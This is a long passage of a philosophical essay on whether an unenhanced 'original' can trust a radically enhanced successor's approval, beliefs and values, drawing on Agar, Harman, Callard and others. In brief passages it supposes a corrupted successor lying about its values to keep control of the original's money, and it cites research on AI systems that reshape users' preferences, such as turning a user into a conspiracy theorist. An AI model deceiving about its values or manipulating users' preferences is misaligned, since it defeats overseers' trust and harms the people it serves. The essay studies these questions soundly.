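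The change justifies the shift as well as causing it. A townsman who can no longer love his wife is not mistaken to see little point in spending the evening with her, because those evenings no longer give him anything he wants.

Suppose a chemist found an injection that would restore the townsman's old feelings. He would refuse it, and by his new values he would be right, because it would bring back grief and fear in return for things he does not want. Agar calls a change like this rationally irreversible, meaning that the changed person's own values give them good reason not to undo it. Yet the townsman also had good reason to avoid the change while he was still human, and he may have reasoned well both times. An enhancement that engineers know how to reverse may therefore be less safe than it sounds. The manic patient's doctors could adjust his electrodes and ask him again, but a successor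 far cleverer than anyone around it would probably decide for itself whether to go back.

Agar accepts that transformative changes can be positive, as when children mature. He counts a change as negative if it leaves the person with a worse way of evaluating the things that make up their life. He expects radical enhancement to be negative, partly because new standards of what is memorable and valuable would replace the old ones. For example, a mathematician might be proud of a theorem that took her ten years to prove, while her successor could prove it in a morning and see no reason to remember it.

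But whether a change seems positive or negative depends on who is judging. Most adults are glad that they grew up, but the townspeople are also glad that the pods came. People's approval alone therefore does not show whether the change they went through was positive or negative.

Agar, writing with McDonald, also uses the biblical story of Job to discuss enhancement. Job is rich and pious, with seven sons and three daughters. God allows Satan to test his faith, and Job loses his herds, his children and his health. In the end God gives him twice as many animals as before, and Job has another seven sons and three daughters and lives another 140 years.

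Suppose that on the day before his troubles began, Job had seen himself as the old man at the end of the story. Even if the old man was contented, Job would have had little reason to feel reassured, because he loved the ten children he would lose. The old man might be unable to wish that the ten children born later had never existed. A successor could likewise be devoted to friends and projects that it has only because it gave up the original's.

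### When future gladness is a good reason

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad of it later. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, Harman (2009) tries to explain why this works in some cases and not in others. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded, apparently without error, that she should work.

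The same reasoning would be wrong for a drug that made her choose badly and feel happy about it. It would also be wrong for an expensive expedition if she knew that misleading evidence she found there would convince her that she had made an important discovery. In both cases her later gladness would rest on a mistake or a distortion.

Harman is more interested in cases where the later gladness is reasonable. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love her child and be glad that she had him. She may accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish she had, because then he would not exist. But it does not follow that she should have a baby at fourteen. Her later preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, whom she does not yet love.

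Harman also considers parents who can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they decline it, deafness will shape their child's character and friendships, and they and the child may later be glad of the person the child has become. Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable but that the parents should still choose the implant. That recommendation depends on her view that deafness limits people's lives in ways its benefits do not outweigh, which she admits is controversial and many deaf people reject. She could give up that view and still make her more general point that people can reasonably value who they have become even if they had no reason beforehand to become that way.

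She uses these cases against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, someone who reasonably expects to have a certain reasonable preference in the future, and to be no worse at knowing or evaluating things by then, should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and then. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people come to love others and their characters change.

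The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the different child she had then. Someone might offer this as a simpler explanation of why her reasoning fails. Harman agrees that it shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but it doesn't show what. People often say you can't go wrong when you would be glad either way, but the girl can make the wrong choice. People also shouldn't choose an option just because it would make them gladdest. A mother of four who can only just cope might be passionately glad of a fifth child, and only mildly glad to have been prudent, even if a fifth child would make the whole family much worse off.

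The case closest to enhancement is about joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Harman imagines that she doesn't mind her "laziness" and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits. She argues that it would be a mistake to enlist on the basis of this future approval, although she admits that this is harder to see here. If the new traits are better, there may be other good reasons to enlist. But she would come to value them because she had acquired them, so her approval would be poor evidence that they were better.

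She concludes that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually some reason to think it right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. It is a good reason when the same fact explains both the gladness and why the choice is right. For example, finishing the paper would make things go better, which is why she would be glad to have done it. The reason fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. People who do not know of such a fact may reason well and still reach a false conclusion, but those well aware of it reason badly if they ignore it.

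An original can usually foresee at least one of these problems. A successor that had spent years thinking in ways the original could not follow would probably struggle to imagine having stayed the original. It might also have friends it could only have made with an enhanced mind. The original should therefore give little weight to how glad it would be afterwards, even if that gladness would be entirely reasonable.

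Regret might be more useful. Harman considers the proposal that people should do something if they would reasonably be glad to have done it and would also reasonably regret not having done it. None of her cases counts against this proposal, but she leaves open whether it is right. Reasonable attachments can make people glad of a worse outcome, so reasonable aversions might also make people regret a better one. The proposal has some appeal for an original deciding whether to be enhanced, because if it refused, any regret would come from a being that the enhancement had not changed.

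### How much approval moves the odds

We can work out how much a successor's approval should affect the original's opinion. A successor is "faithful" if it has kept the original's final values, or has revised them only in ways the original's own standards allow, and "corrupted" otherwise. Suppose the original thinks the two equally likely, and that 98 per cent of faithful successors and 95 per cent of corrupted ones would approve of the change. These figures are invented, but they fit the idea that a change in someone's values usually changes the standards by which they judge it. The few faithful successors that disapprove might be miserable despite having kept every ideal.

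Imagine 1,000 successors of each kind. We would expect 980 faithful ones and 950 corrupted ones to approve, which makes 1,930 in all. The probability that a successor is faithful, given that it approves, is therefore

980 ÷ (980 + 950) ≈ 0.51

The successor's approval has raised the original's estimate that the successor is faithful from 50 per cent to about 51. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, but it would be rare. Only 70 of the 2,000 successors would disapprove, 20 of them faithful and 50 corrupted, so a successor that disapproved would have about a 29 per cent chance of being faithful.

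The strength of approval as evidence that a successor is faithful depends on the ratio between the approval rates of faithful and corrupted successors. Suppose the probability that the successor is faithful is initially 50 per cent. If 98 per cent of faithful successors and 20 per cent of corrupted ones would approve, approval raises that probability to about 83 per cent. If the rates are 40 and 2 per cent, approval raises it to about 95 per cent, even though most faithful successors would not approve. Approval can also count slightly against a successor. Suppose the original is very self-critical. Faithful successors keep this habit, so only 90 per cent of them approve, while corrupted ones lose it, so 99 per cent approve. Approval then lowers the probability to about 48 per cent.

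So approval is informative when corrupted successors would be much less likely to give it than faithful ones. This could happen if the change damaged some values but spared the ones the successor uses to judge the damage. For example, a man made short-tempered by an operation might still want to be a patient father, and so regret the operation. If a man was glad of his operation, that would be some evidence that it had not made him short-tempered. The pods spare no values that could lead a successor to regret the change.

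It might also help for an original to ask its successor whether it still cares about the things the original cared about. The townspeople, for example, approve of what happened to them but openly admit that they no longer love anyone. A corrupted successor might likewise truthfully say no, or it might lie, for instance if it wanted to keep managing the original's money. Whether this question is better than asking about approval depends on how likely corrupted successors are to be honest.

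The people who carry out the enhancement can unintentionally make approval less informative. Suppose a company tests many versions of an enhancement and drops every one that leaves its users dissatisfied. Nearly all the successors it then produces will approve of the change, including nearly all the corrupted ones. The company's high satisfaction figures will therefore be almost no evidence of whether its customers have kept their values.

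Asking more successors may not help much either. In Paul's vampire case, the bite may itself make people approve, so the tenth friend's enthusiasm adds little evidence to the first friend's. More reports would be useful if the original already knew how often faithful and corrupted successors approve, because the original could then compare the observed approval rate with those two rates. But someone would have to learn those rates by identifying faithful and corrupted successors other than by their approval, and nobody could have done this before the first radical enhancement.

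### The original's disapproval

The original's reaction is open to a similar objection. The town's doctor is horrified by his neighbours because he still has human values, just as they are contented because they have lost them. Horror at a future self can also be a mistake. A man in 1900 who believes that women should not vote might be appalled to learn that he will one day campaign for women's suffrage and be proud of it. But he might come to change his mind by talking to his daughters and noticing that his arguments were bad, which are ways of changing that he already respects.

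If an original would disapprove of 90 per cent of corrupted successors, but also of 85 per cent of faithful ones because they seemed so strange, its disapproval would raise the probability of corruption from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. Its disapproval would be about as uninformative as the successor's approval in the earlier example.

However, the original and the successor are not in quite the same position, because the question is whether the successor shares the original's values, so the original's values set the standard. The doctor doesn't have to prove that love is better than tranquillity, only that he values love and his neighbours do not. Agar (2014) makes a related point about choosing enhancement in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He thinks that being a chimpanzee or a "posthuman" is not objectively inferior, but that becoming either would be imprudent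 for him, given his own values.

This gives the original the right to say what the standard is, but does not make it good at applying the standard. For example, the woman who poisoned ants might be dismayed if her successor rearranged the whole house to protect them, even though the successor still shared her concern for animals.

Researchers who study AI systems that influence their users have met the same problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more once it had. If designers judge the system only by Bob's final preferences, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. They call this standard a "carte blanche" for influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use a related idea, "reflective endorsement",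 the degree to which people support what happened when they judge it by the preferences they end up with. The converted Bob might fully endorse what happened, so this test alone could not protect him. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other requirements, including limits on manipulation.

### Whether the later self is the better judge

People sometimes have good reason to trust a later self over an earlier one. Parents should not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasively the child argues for it. Agar's reason is that adults have rational capacities that children lack, so the adult's desires will be better informed. A radically enhanced successor would have greater capacities than its original, so it might seem to deserve the same authority.

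Agar replies that most children want to grow up and are excited about doing what their parents do, which takes adult abilities. He accepts that adults who expect to be radically enhanced should also judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. But those who do not expect this can reject the authority of an imagined enhanced judge who thinks their love for a spouse, or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen, is worthless.

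This is a problem for someone who has not yet decided. The enhanced self may approve of the choice, but it has authority only if the person chooses enhancement. They would need some other reason to trust that self before choosing, and philosophers have proposed several conditions under which a later or better-informed self deserves trust.

#### Judges who know both sides

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that we find out which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not just because they feel a moral obligation to, it is the better pleasure. Mill thought it was better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. If the pig disagreed, he thought, this was because it knew only its own side of the question.

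A competent judge of the change must be able to enjoy both ways of living as well as remember them. A successor seems to be the judge Mill wanted, since it remembers being unenhanced and the original has never been enhanced. But the townspeople also remember being human, and nobody would let them decide whether love was worth having. Mill considered a similar difficulty, that many people who enjoy poetry or learning in their youth later settle for idler pleasures, although they have known both. He answered that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, which dies easily if people do not use it.

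An original could look for signs of this by inviting its successor to an evening with old friends and seeing whether it laughed at the same jokes. But if the successor sat through the evening politely and said that it now preferred something else, it might have lost the capacity to enjoy friendship, or it might have kept that capacity and found something better. Adults who give up noughts and crosses cannot enjoy the game as they did at five, but they have not suffered an injury. The original could not know whether its successor was more like these adults or the townspeople without already understanding how the successor's values had changed.

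Even a perfectly competent judge could tell the original only which pleasures were better, not whether the two still shared values.

#### Trusting a later self's beliefs

Philosophers have stated most exactly what it would mean to trust a later self's beliefs. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle called Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) had defended in an earlier paper. People should treat their future selves as experts. Roughly, their present credence in any claim should equal the credence they expect to have later:

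P_now(A) = Σ x × P_now(P_later(A) = x)

Here A is the claim, and each *x* is a credence in A that the person might later have. The sum weights each *x* by how likely the person now thinks she is to have that credence. Suppose a woman with a sore wrist is about to have an X-ray. She thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will be 90 per cent confident that the wrist is broken, and an even chance that she will be 10 per cent confident. Today she should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent confident. If she were more confident than that, she would be ignoring what she expects the X-ray to show.

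The Reflection Principle has exceptions. According to van Fraassen, most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair him. Ulysses might have expected the song to make him believe that steering towards the rocks was a good idea, but he would have been foolish to believe this in advance. He had his crew tie him to the mast. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) describes the original principle as covering learning and other favourable changes in belief. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that the principle, as a claim about whose beliefs have authority, does not apply to people whose thinking is less than ideal.

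Where the principle applies, it gives an original good reason to trust its successor about many things. If the successor has learned a lot, reasons better and is almost certain that a bridge will collapse, the original should stay off it. But as Harman argues, this trust in the successor's beliefs does not automatically extend to its desires.

The original might get around this problem by asking how confident the successor is that they share the same final values, and adopting the same credence. This could work because whether they share those values is a factual question. Differences in what they want would not matter as long as the successor remembered the original's values accurately, judged the matter soberly and reported its opinion honestly. The townspeople might be good judges of this, because the pods seem to have left their memories and reasoning intact.

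However, some changes would distort exactly this judgement. A successor that had stopped caring about animals might also come to believe that the original never really cared about them and had only been squeamish. It could be brilliant at mathematics and engineering and still be wrong about this. The original could therefore have excellent evidence that its successor was a better thinker in general without knowing that the successor was a better judge of this question. In Homer's story, the sorceress Circe warned Ulysses about the sirens, but the first person to be radically enhanced would have nobody to tell them beforehand which questions their successor would get wrong.

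#### Trusting a later self's desires

A corresponding principle for desires is more modest than it sounds. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls it Desire Reflection and suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* states informally that if something is desirable given every possible answer to some question, it is already desirable. For example, if a man would want to visit his aunt whether he learned that it was going to rain or that it was not, he doesn't need to check the forecast before wanting to go.

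Even this much is controversial. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds against Arntzenius that people facing certain unusual decisions can rationally choose what they know they will regret. But the published version of *No Regrets* notes a limit that matters more for an original. Desire Reflection does not rule out foreseeable changes of taste, so a child who knows she will like olives at 30 does not have to like them now. The principle applies to people who learn more about how to get what they want, and it does not require them to defer to a later self who has come to want something else.

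*Desire Reflection* says that the principles for beliefs and desires are both plausible only if nothing like a knock on the head comes between the earlier and later selves. Once such cases are excluded, the principle for desires follows from the principle for beliefs. So on this account, if a later self's desires deserve trust, they deserve it because of what that self has learned.

To rely on Desire Reflection, an original would have to know that its successor's desires had changed only because of new information. But then it would already know that the enhancement had not changed the successor's intrinsic values. The principle therefore could not help the original find out whether its successor was faithful, though it could help the original decide what to do about the wishes of a successor it already knew to be faithful.

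#### Fully informed advisers

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, connects a person's good with the advice of an idealised version of that person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear liquids instead. Railton imagines this idealised Lonnie as an adviser who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's character and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's test is what this adviser would want Lonnie to want in Lonnie's situation, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself.

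Asking whether the successor would advise the original to change is better than asking whether the successor is glad it changed. A successor could love its enhanced life and still advise the original against enhancement, because it knew the original well and could see that the change would take away what the original cared about most. A kind successor might also recognise that the original had good reason to stay as it was.

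David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that anyone could be such an adviser. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser would have to know what each was like from the inside. But the experience of some lives depends on ignorance of others, so someone who has vividly experienced a hundred other ways of life cannot feel what it is like to be a villager who has known only her own. The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forgetting the others each time, and then remember them all at the end. Sobel thinks this creates new difficulties, because the adviser would still compare the lives from one particular point of view, and the shock of recovering so many memories might affect the comparison.

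He also worries about how such an adviser would see the person it advises. Most people would dread severe brain damage, and some might say they would rather die. A vastly better-informed self might feel the same about returning to the ordinary person's condition. It might sincerely conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, and the ordinary person would be right to ignore this advice. A successor's low opinion of unenhanced life could likewise come from dread of returning to it.

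Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that information alone does not determine how someone will react, because character affects what people notice and how they respond to it. A shy man and a gregarious one could know the same facts about a party and still disagree about whether it would be worth going to. Giving a person every relevant experience would also change their character. The fully informed self who advises them may then be so unlike them that it isn't clear why its wishes should matter to them.

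An original could sometimes tell that its successor was better informed. But it could not confirm that the successor was fully informed, for the same reason it could not confirm that the successor had met Lewis's ideal conditions. It would also need to know that the successor was advising it for the original's sake. A successor that had become indifferent to the original might describe the original's options accurately and then recommend whichever was most convenient for the successor. Lonnie can trust his adviser because Railton stipulates that the adviser is still Lonnie, with better information, but an original cannot stipulate this about its successor.

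Rosati also thinks that people must be able to see, from their present point of view, why an adviser's judgement should count for them. People can do this when the improvement is modest. A woman who knows she judges people unfairly when tired can see that she will judge better after a night's sleep, and she can trust tomorrow's opinion without knowing what it will be. She may also trust someone who has practised for years the patience she is only beginning to learn, because she already understands a little of what that person does well.

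## Aspiration as work towards a value one only partly grasps

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) explains how people can work to acquire a value they only partly grasp, like the woman who is beginning to learn patience. If an original could approach its successor's values in this way, it might have an alternative to judging them by its own values or taking the successor's word for them.

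### The student who wants to love music

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells it with two students, Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad would be content to get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse a shortcut that left her no closer to loving it. For now she has to force herself to sit through symphonies, using tricks that someone who already loved music would not need. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and she fantasises about going to concerts.

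Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she said it was for the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, Callard argues that we cannot simply add the two reasons either, because that would describe a music-lover who was, strangely, taking a music appreciation class.

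Jane already likes music a little, but this weak desire explains only why she would listen to the small amount she now enjoys, not why she would try to enjoy it more. According to Hartman's *Book Review* (2018) of Callard's book, standard decision theory would count such a student as irrational, because another course, such as psychology, would satisfy her present desires much better.

*Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016) introduced a new kind of reason to explain such cases. A proleptic reason has two faces. The near face appeals to Jane as she is now, who cares about grades and would like to seem cultured. The far face is the value of music as she will appreciate it later, if her efforts succeed. Callard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that a true aspirant is embarrassed that grades and appearances matter to her, and is trying to become someone who doesn't need them.

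Jane cannot give her whole reason on any one evening. She can describe its near face, which she knows is inadequate, but she cannot yet see its far face clearly. Callard notes that even when the student buys a bus pass to get to class, she does not really know why she is buying it, because she does not really know why she is taking the class. Years later she may be able to explain both. In the interview, Callard compares an aspirant to an arrow in flight. A list of the arrow's positions would leave out its motion, just as a list of Jane's desires at each moment would leave out that she is trying to change them.

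### What does not count as aspiration

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which is the pursuit of a large change whose value the person already fully grasps. Someone who wants to make a million dollars and knows exactly what they will get out of it is ambitious. Ambition can turn into aspiration. A person might choose a career for its salary and then realise how much they have to learn about what makes the work worth doing.

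She also distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which people train themselves in order to satisfy a desire they already have. A man who wants to be healthy might join a gym, expecting to grow to like exercise. The liking would be new, but he wants it for the sake of his health, which he already valued. Taking a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes is similar. A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine describes this as acting on oneself to get something else one desires.

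In the interview with Marshall, Callard also does not count a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" as an aspirant, unless she is looking for something more specific. Aspirants reach for a particular value rather than waiting to see which values make an impression on them.

Many people who wanted to become more intelligent would therefore not be aspirants. An emulation that sought enhancement to cure a disease would be ambitious, and one that wanted to be less lazy about its existing projects would be cultivating itself. One that just wanted to become cleverer and see what it then cared about would be like the traveller. All three might end up with new values, but none would have worked towards them.

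### The problem of self-creation

It may seem impossible to give oneself a new value. Callard adapts an argument that the philosopher Galen Strawson used against moral responsibility. If the new value follows from a person's old ones, they have only worked out the consequences of what they already cared about. If it does not, it arrived by accident or through outside influence, and they did not rationally bring it about.

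Suppose a father who hates cooking realises that his children will be healthy only if he learns to value it. This alone does not explain why he comes to value cooking, because he could have come to care less about their health instead. If he changes because he loves his children more than he hates cooking, his old values determined the change. If nothing in his old values favoured either course, he changed on a whim. If we then ask where his love for his children came from, the same problem arises, and eventually we reach a child too young to have chosen anything.

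Deciding that one ought to have a value does not solve the problem, because one can decide this without yet having the value. A feminist might conclude that her principles commit her to caring about some form of political activism, yet remain indifferent to it.

The dilemma requires the two selves to be rationally connected, but it also requires the later self to have a value that does not derive from the earlier self's. Callard argues that these requirements conflict only if the earlier self's values have to justify the later self's. In aspiration, Callard thinks, the later self's values justify the earlier self's, which makes the earlier self "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Jane's first attempts at listening, for example, are good or bad by the standard of the music-lover she is trying to become.

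Callard separates causes from standards, so her account does not require the future to cause the past. Jane goes to tonight's concert because of her present, hazy idea of what music has to offer, and perhaps partly because of the chocolate. The later Jane only provides the standard for judging whether that idea was on the right track.

Callard argues against the view that the value of music guides Jane directly and that her later self has no special role. On Callard's account, Jane's responses to music make sense only as stages on the way to better ones. If Jane pinches herself to stay awake during a symphony, she is not appreciating it. The pinch counts as a response to the value of music only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself.

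On this view, if an original had aspired to its successor's values, the successor would be entitled to judge how well the original had understood them, but the original would not be entitled to judge the successor in the same way. The successor would have this authority because the original had been working towards those values, not because the successor came later or was cleverer. The contented townspeople in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* came later than the humans they replaced, but they would lack this authority because those humans had not been working towards a life without love. The authority would probably also be limited to the value in question. The later Jane may know better than she did as a student what is good about a symphony, but this does not make her the better judge of how to treat her sister.

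Successful aspirants end up with a value they did not have at the start. In the interview, however, Callard says that a new desire can be the fullest expression of an old one. She gives the example of Alcibiades, an Athenian so ambitious that he would rather die than rule only the Greeks. Socrates tries to show him that his desire to rule the world is really a desire for wisdom and virtue. If Socrates is right, an Alcibiades who became a philosopher would have kept something important from his earlier self. But Alcibiades would find this hard to confirm beforehand, and anyone trying to recruit him to another cause could tell him a similar story.

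### Becoming a parent, in one decision or over years

Paul's examples usually involve a single choice, made before the person knows what they would need to know. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both assume that the person decides to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself. Callard thinks this leaves out most of what happens. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that for Callard, the moment when a couple say "let's go for it" about having children is part of a much longer process. They may already have spent years imagining life with children, watching other families and reading about parenthood. By the time they decide, a parent's concerns are partly familiar to them, though not yet fully their own.

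Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, doubts that this preparation goes far enough, because a babysitter can go home and having a child is not just more babysitting. He adds that many parents say they changed the instant they first met their newborn, and that such a change is hard to see as a rational process. Callard could accept that some of the change is sudden, as long as the parents had already begun to care about what they would discover.

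Callard and Paul also disagree about what can guide people through such a change. If Callard is right that Paul cannot rank one discovery above another, a woman who only wants to find out who she will become has as much reason to enter a convent as to have a child. An aspirant has at least an inkling of one particular value, which gives her a reason to choose one path over the other. Hartman reports that Callard also defends the grief of people who learn they are infertile, which seems irrational on Paul's approach. This grief makes sense if they have already started to value being parents.

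A single operation that made someone vastly more intelligent would fit Paul's account better than Callard's. The patient would decide, fall asleep and wake up changed. Any aspiring would have to happen before or after the operation, although enhancement in small steps might leave more room for it.

### Whether aspiration needs a new kind of reason

Katsafanas agrees that people work to acquire new values, but he thinks ordinary reasons can explain how they do it. His example is running, which he once hated but wanted to enjoy. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, and these were reason enough to keep going. Running then became easier, and he began to notice things he had missed, such as the satisfaction of controlling his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. His reasons changed along the way, but he had good ones at every stage.

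He also doubts that Jane's reasons need special treatment just because they do not simply add up. A skilled athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him. If he wanted only to win, he could play against children, and if he wanted only difficulty, he could tie his shoes together. The two desires combine into an ordinary reason to look for strong but beatable opponents.

Callard's comparison with the arrow suggests a reply to Katsafanas. He lists the runner's reasons at each stage but leaves out the runner's attempt to change them. Katsafanas could answer that from the start the runner wanted to enjoy running, and that this desire belongs on the list. Callard denies that an attempt to acquire a desire is just another desire, but it is not obvious why the runner's case requires this distinction.

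An original could work towards new values whichever of them is right, but their disagreement affects how much authority the successor has. If ordinary desires explain the whole process, the earlier self may not be accountable to the later one. A man who has come to love running knows more about it than he used to, but that alone doesn't make him the standard for judging whether he was right to start.

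### How much the aspirant already grasps

Wolfson mainly objects that Callard says her aspirants partly grasp a value, but then describes people who do not grasp it at all. The near face of a proleptic reason is a reason Callard's music student already has, the far face is one she does not have yet, and he finds nothing in between. He also thinks the student hardly seems to want to listen to music. She bribes herself, seeks her teacher's approval and worries about her progress, whereas people who have just fallen in love, he points out, don't have to force themselves to pay attention to each other. He suspects that she feels guilty, or that her vanity is hurt, because she cannot appreciate something other people admire.

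He describes a different student, who has heard a piece of music that moved or puzzled her, or has seen friends absorbed in something she could not hear. She takes the class because she is curious. If asked why, she can say that she likes music and can tell there is more in it to like. This is a good enough reason for a learner, and she does not need to appeal to a better one that her future self would have.

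Katsafanas makes the related point that people seldom understand their goals completely. A man arguing with a friend about who was at fault may not notice that he is arguing out of jealousy, but he is still arguing intentionally. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, and Katsafanas thinks this is enough.

Callard answers some of this in her chapter. She distinguishes an aspirant's ignorance from ordinary vagueness about a goal. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided what to do can already see that they should finish their work first, because the part of the goal they know is enough to guide them. Jane cannot separate the part of her goal she knows from the part she does not, because she may learn that she was wrong about what she was looking for. Callard also accepts that aspirants are more concerned with themselves than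 they should be. When someone who is trying to become kind hurts a friend, part of their attention goes to their own lack of progress, because they are not yet fully kind.

Wolfson's student seems more likely to end up loving music. But there are also people like Callard's student, who believe that something is valuable and cannot yet feel why. An original might be in either position. It might have felt drawn to something its successor cares about, or it might only believe, on the successor's word, that there is something worth caring about, in which case it would have much less to guide it.

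### A partial grasp of a more intelligent being's values

Wolfson describes a city-dweller who dreams of starting a farm but knows nothing about farming. He wonders whether such a person even wants to run a farm. An original that hoped to acquire "whatever my successor values" might be no better off, because it could name its goal but would know little else about it. Callard herself allows, in a passage Wolfson quotes, that aspiration may turn into "flailing" without some grip on the value.

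Part of Jane's grasp of music is that she can enjoy a simple tune, hear that one performance is livelier than another, and see that a good grade would be no substitute for what she is after. An original would have a similar grasp of one of its successor's values if it responded to simple examples, judged some new ones correctly and rejected obvious substitutes. Suppose the successor values a kind of harmony among all the relationships in a town. The original cannot keep track of a whole town, but it might notice this harmony in a family of four and, with practice, correctly predict what the successor would say about a family of six. It would then know something about what the successor values, beyond the fact that the successor is cleverer.

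Wolfson doubts that new activities often create new values. Only enthusiasts can see what is thrilling about a pommel horse routine, but they are admiring grace, strength and precision, which other people admire in other things. If many of the successor's apparently strange concerns were like this, the original would already have a starting point for understanding them. But it could not start aspiring to something it had no concept of, such as the new options that divided successors A and B, because nothing it had met would give it even an inkling of them. Callard says that people cannot start aspiring by choice either, and that something has to bring them into contact with the value first.

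Even an original that had made a start might be unable to finish. However long it practised on families, it might never be able to take in the harmony of a town without enhancement. As a music student listens, her ear improves and her appreciation grows with it. Enhancement would supply the ability separately, so the successor might understand the town's harmony perfectly without caring about it.

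### Learning without a teacher

Aspirants usually rely on other people. Callard contrasts them with a patient, who wants to be cured and can leave the medical knowledge to a doctor. Jane can't rely on her teacher in that way, because she is trying to learn to appreciate music herself. She relies on the teacher less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. Until she has learned, she also needs others to tell her how well she is doing.

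Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow, and none is trying to value something that nobody else values. Wolfson describes someone who needed much less help. Paul Pena, a blind blues singer, came across the music of Tuva and taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language. But Pena was still learning an existing tradition, and the first person to undergo a radical enhancement would have none to learn from.

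If the original had a copy of itself enhanced, it could ask the copy to teach it, but the copy would also be the successor whose values were in doubt. Jane can compare her teacher's opinions with those of other musicians. If he taught her that only his own compositions were any good, she would soon find that nobody else agreed. An original with a single successor could not get a second opinion from anyone as capable, so it would have to rely on the simple cases it could judge for itself. Several successors that had developed separately might help, unless the enhancement procedure had given them all the same fault.

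People must sometimes have come to value things nobody had valued before, so it must be possible to aspire without an example to follow. But those pioneers had roughly the same abilities as the people around them, so others could try the new thing and say whether they found any value in it. The first successor's unenhanced neighbours might not be able to try what the successor has come to value.

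### Growth or corruption

In the interview, Callard says that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning about value and people cannot learn something that is not true. Thomason explains that, for Callard, a would-be gangster may be ambitious for money and power but cannot aspire to be a gangster, because there is no value there for him to discover. Thomason worries that this takes too moral a view of what is worth pursuing. The singer Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band, Motörhead, to be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". The band could clearly work towards this, and Thomason thinks it would be worth trying to explain what was good about it without making it sound morally improving.

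If Callard is right, anyone who is truly aspiring is safe from corruption. But this would not reassure an original, because people cannot always tell whether they are aspiring. A recruit to a cult, for example, might work hard to love its leader. He wants his new friends' approval, feels there is something he does not yet understand, and is ashamed that his devotion is so weak. He has teachers and practises every day. His situation could feel to him very much like Jane's does to her. Callard would say he is not aspiring, because there is nothing of value for him to learn. But he could hardly know this until later, and by then he might have lost the ability to see it.

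It is hard to tell trying from pretending, even when little is at stake. Thomason imagines taking up yoga and trying to enjoy it. She might feel relaxed, or she might just be telling herself so because she thinks she ought to like yoga, and her friends might not be able to tell either. Callard distinguishes trying from pretending, but she also says that aspirants cannot confidently assess their own actions.

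The recruit could use the values he already has as a check. He might notice that he had begun lying to his family, or that the group would not let him talk to former members. But these values cannot always settle the matter because, as Callard says, pursuing a new value may take people away from much of what they now care about. A student who stops seeing her friends because she is always practising might be growing into a musician or making herself miserable. Callard thinks that at some point someone may be entitled to tell an aspirant to try harder or to give up.

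Jane can also give music a fair try, decide that it isn't for her and drop the class, having lost only a few months. Being able to stop protects her from some mistakes she cannot identify in advance. An original that went through an irreversible operation would lose this protection. If the operation were only rationally irreversible, the original would have to rely on a successor that might not want to stop.

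### Values that engineers install

Suppose that engineers edited Jane's brain overnight and she woke up loving music. Her new love would not follow from her old values. Callard quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle, who contrasts changes that reflect a person's core attitudes with changes caused by "nefarious brain surgery". He thinks that radical changes of the second kind might replace one self with another. Callard argues that aspiration is a third kind of change. Jane's edit would not count as aspiration, because she would not have worked to love music.

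Callard told Marshall that she suspects people cannot acquire values passively, because values cannot be "poured into" anyone, although she had not yet found an argument for this. Her suspicion is hard to believe in the case of the edited Jane. Jane might take joy in good performances, notice differences between them, and be disappointed when she had to miss a concert. Callard herself recognises a music-lover by these signs. It seems more natural to say that Jane values music but did not come to value it through her own agency.

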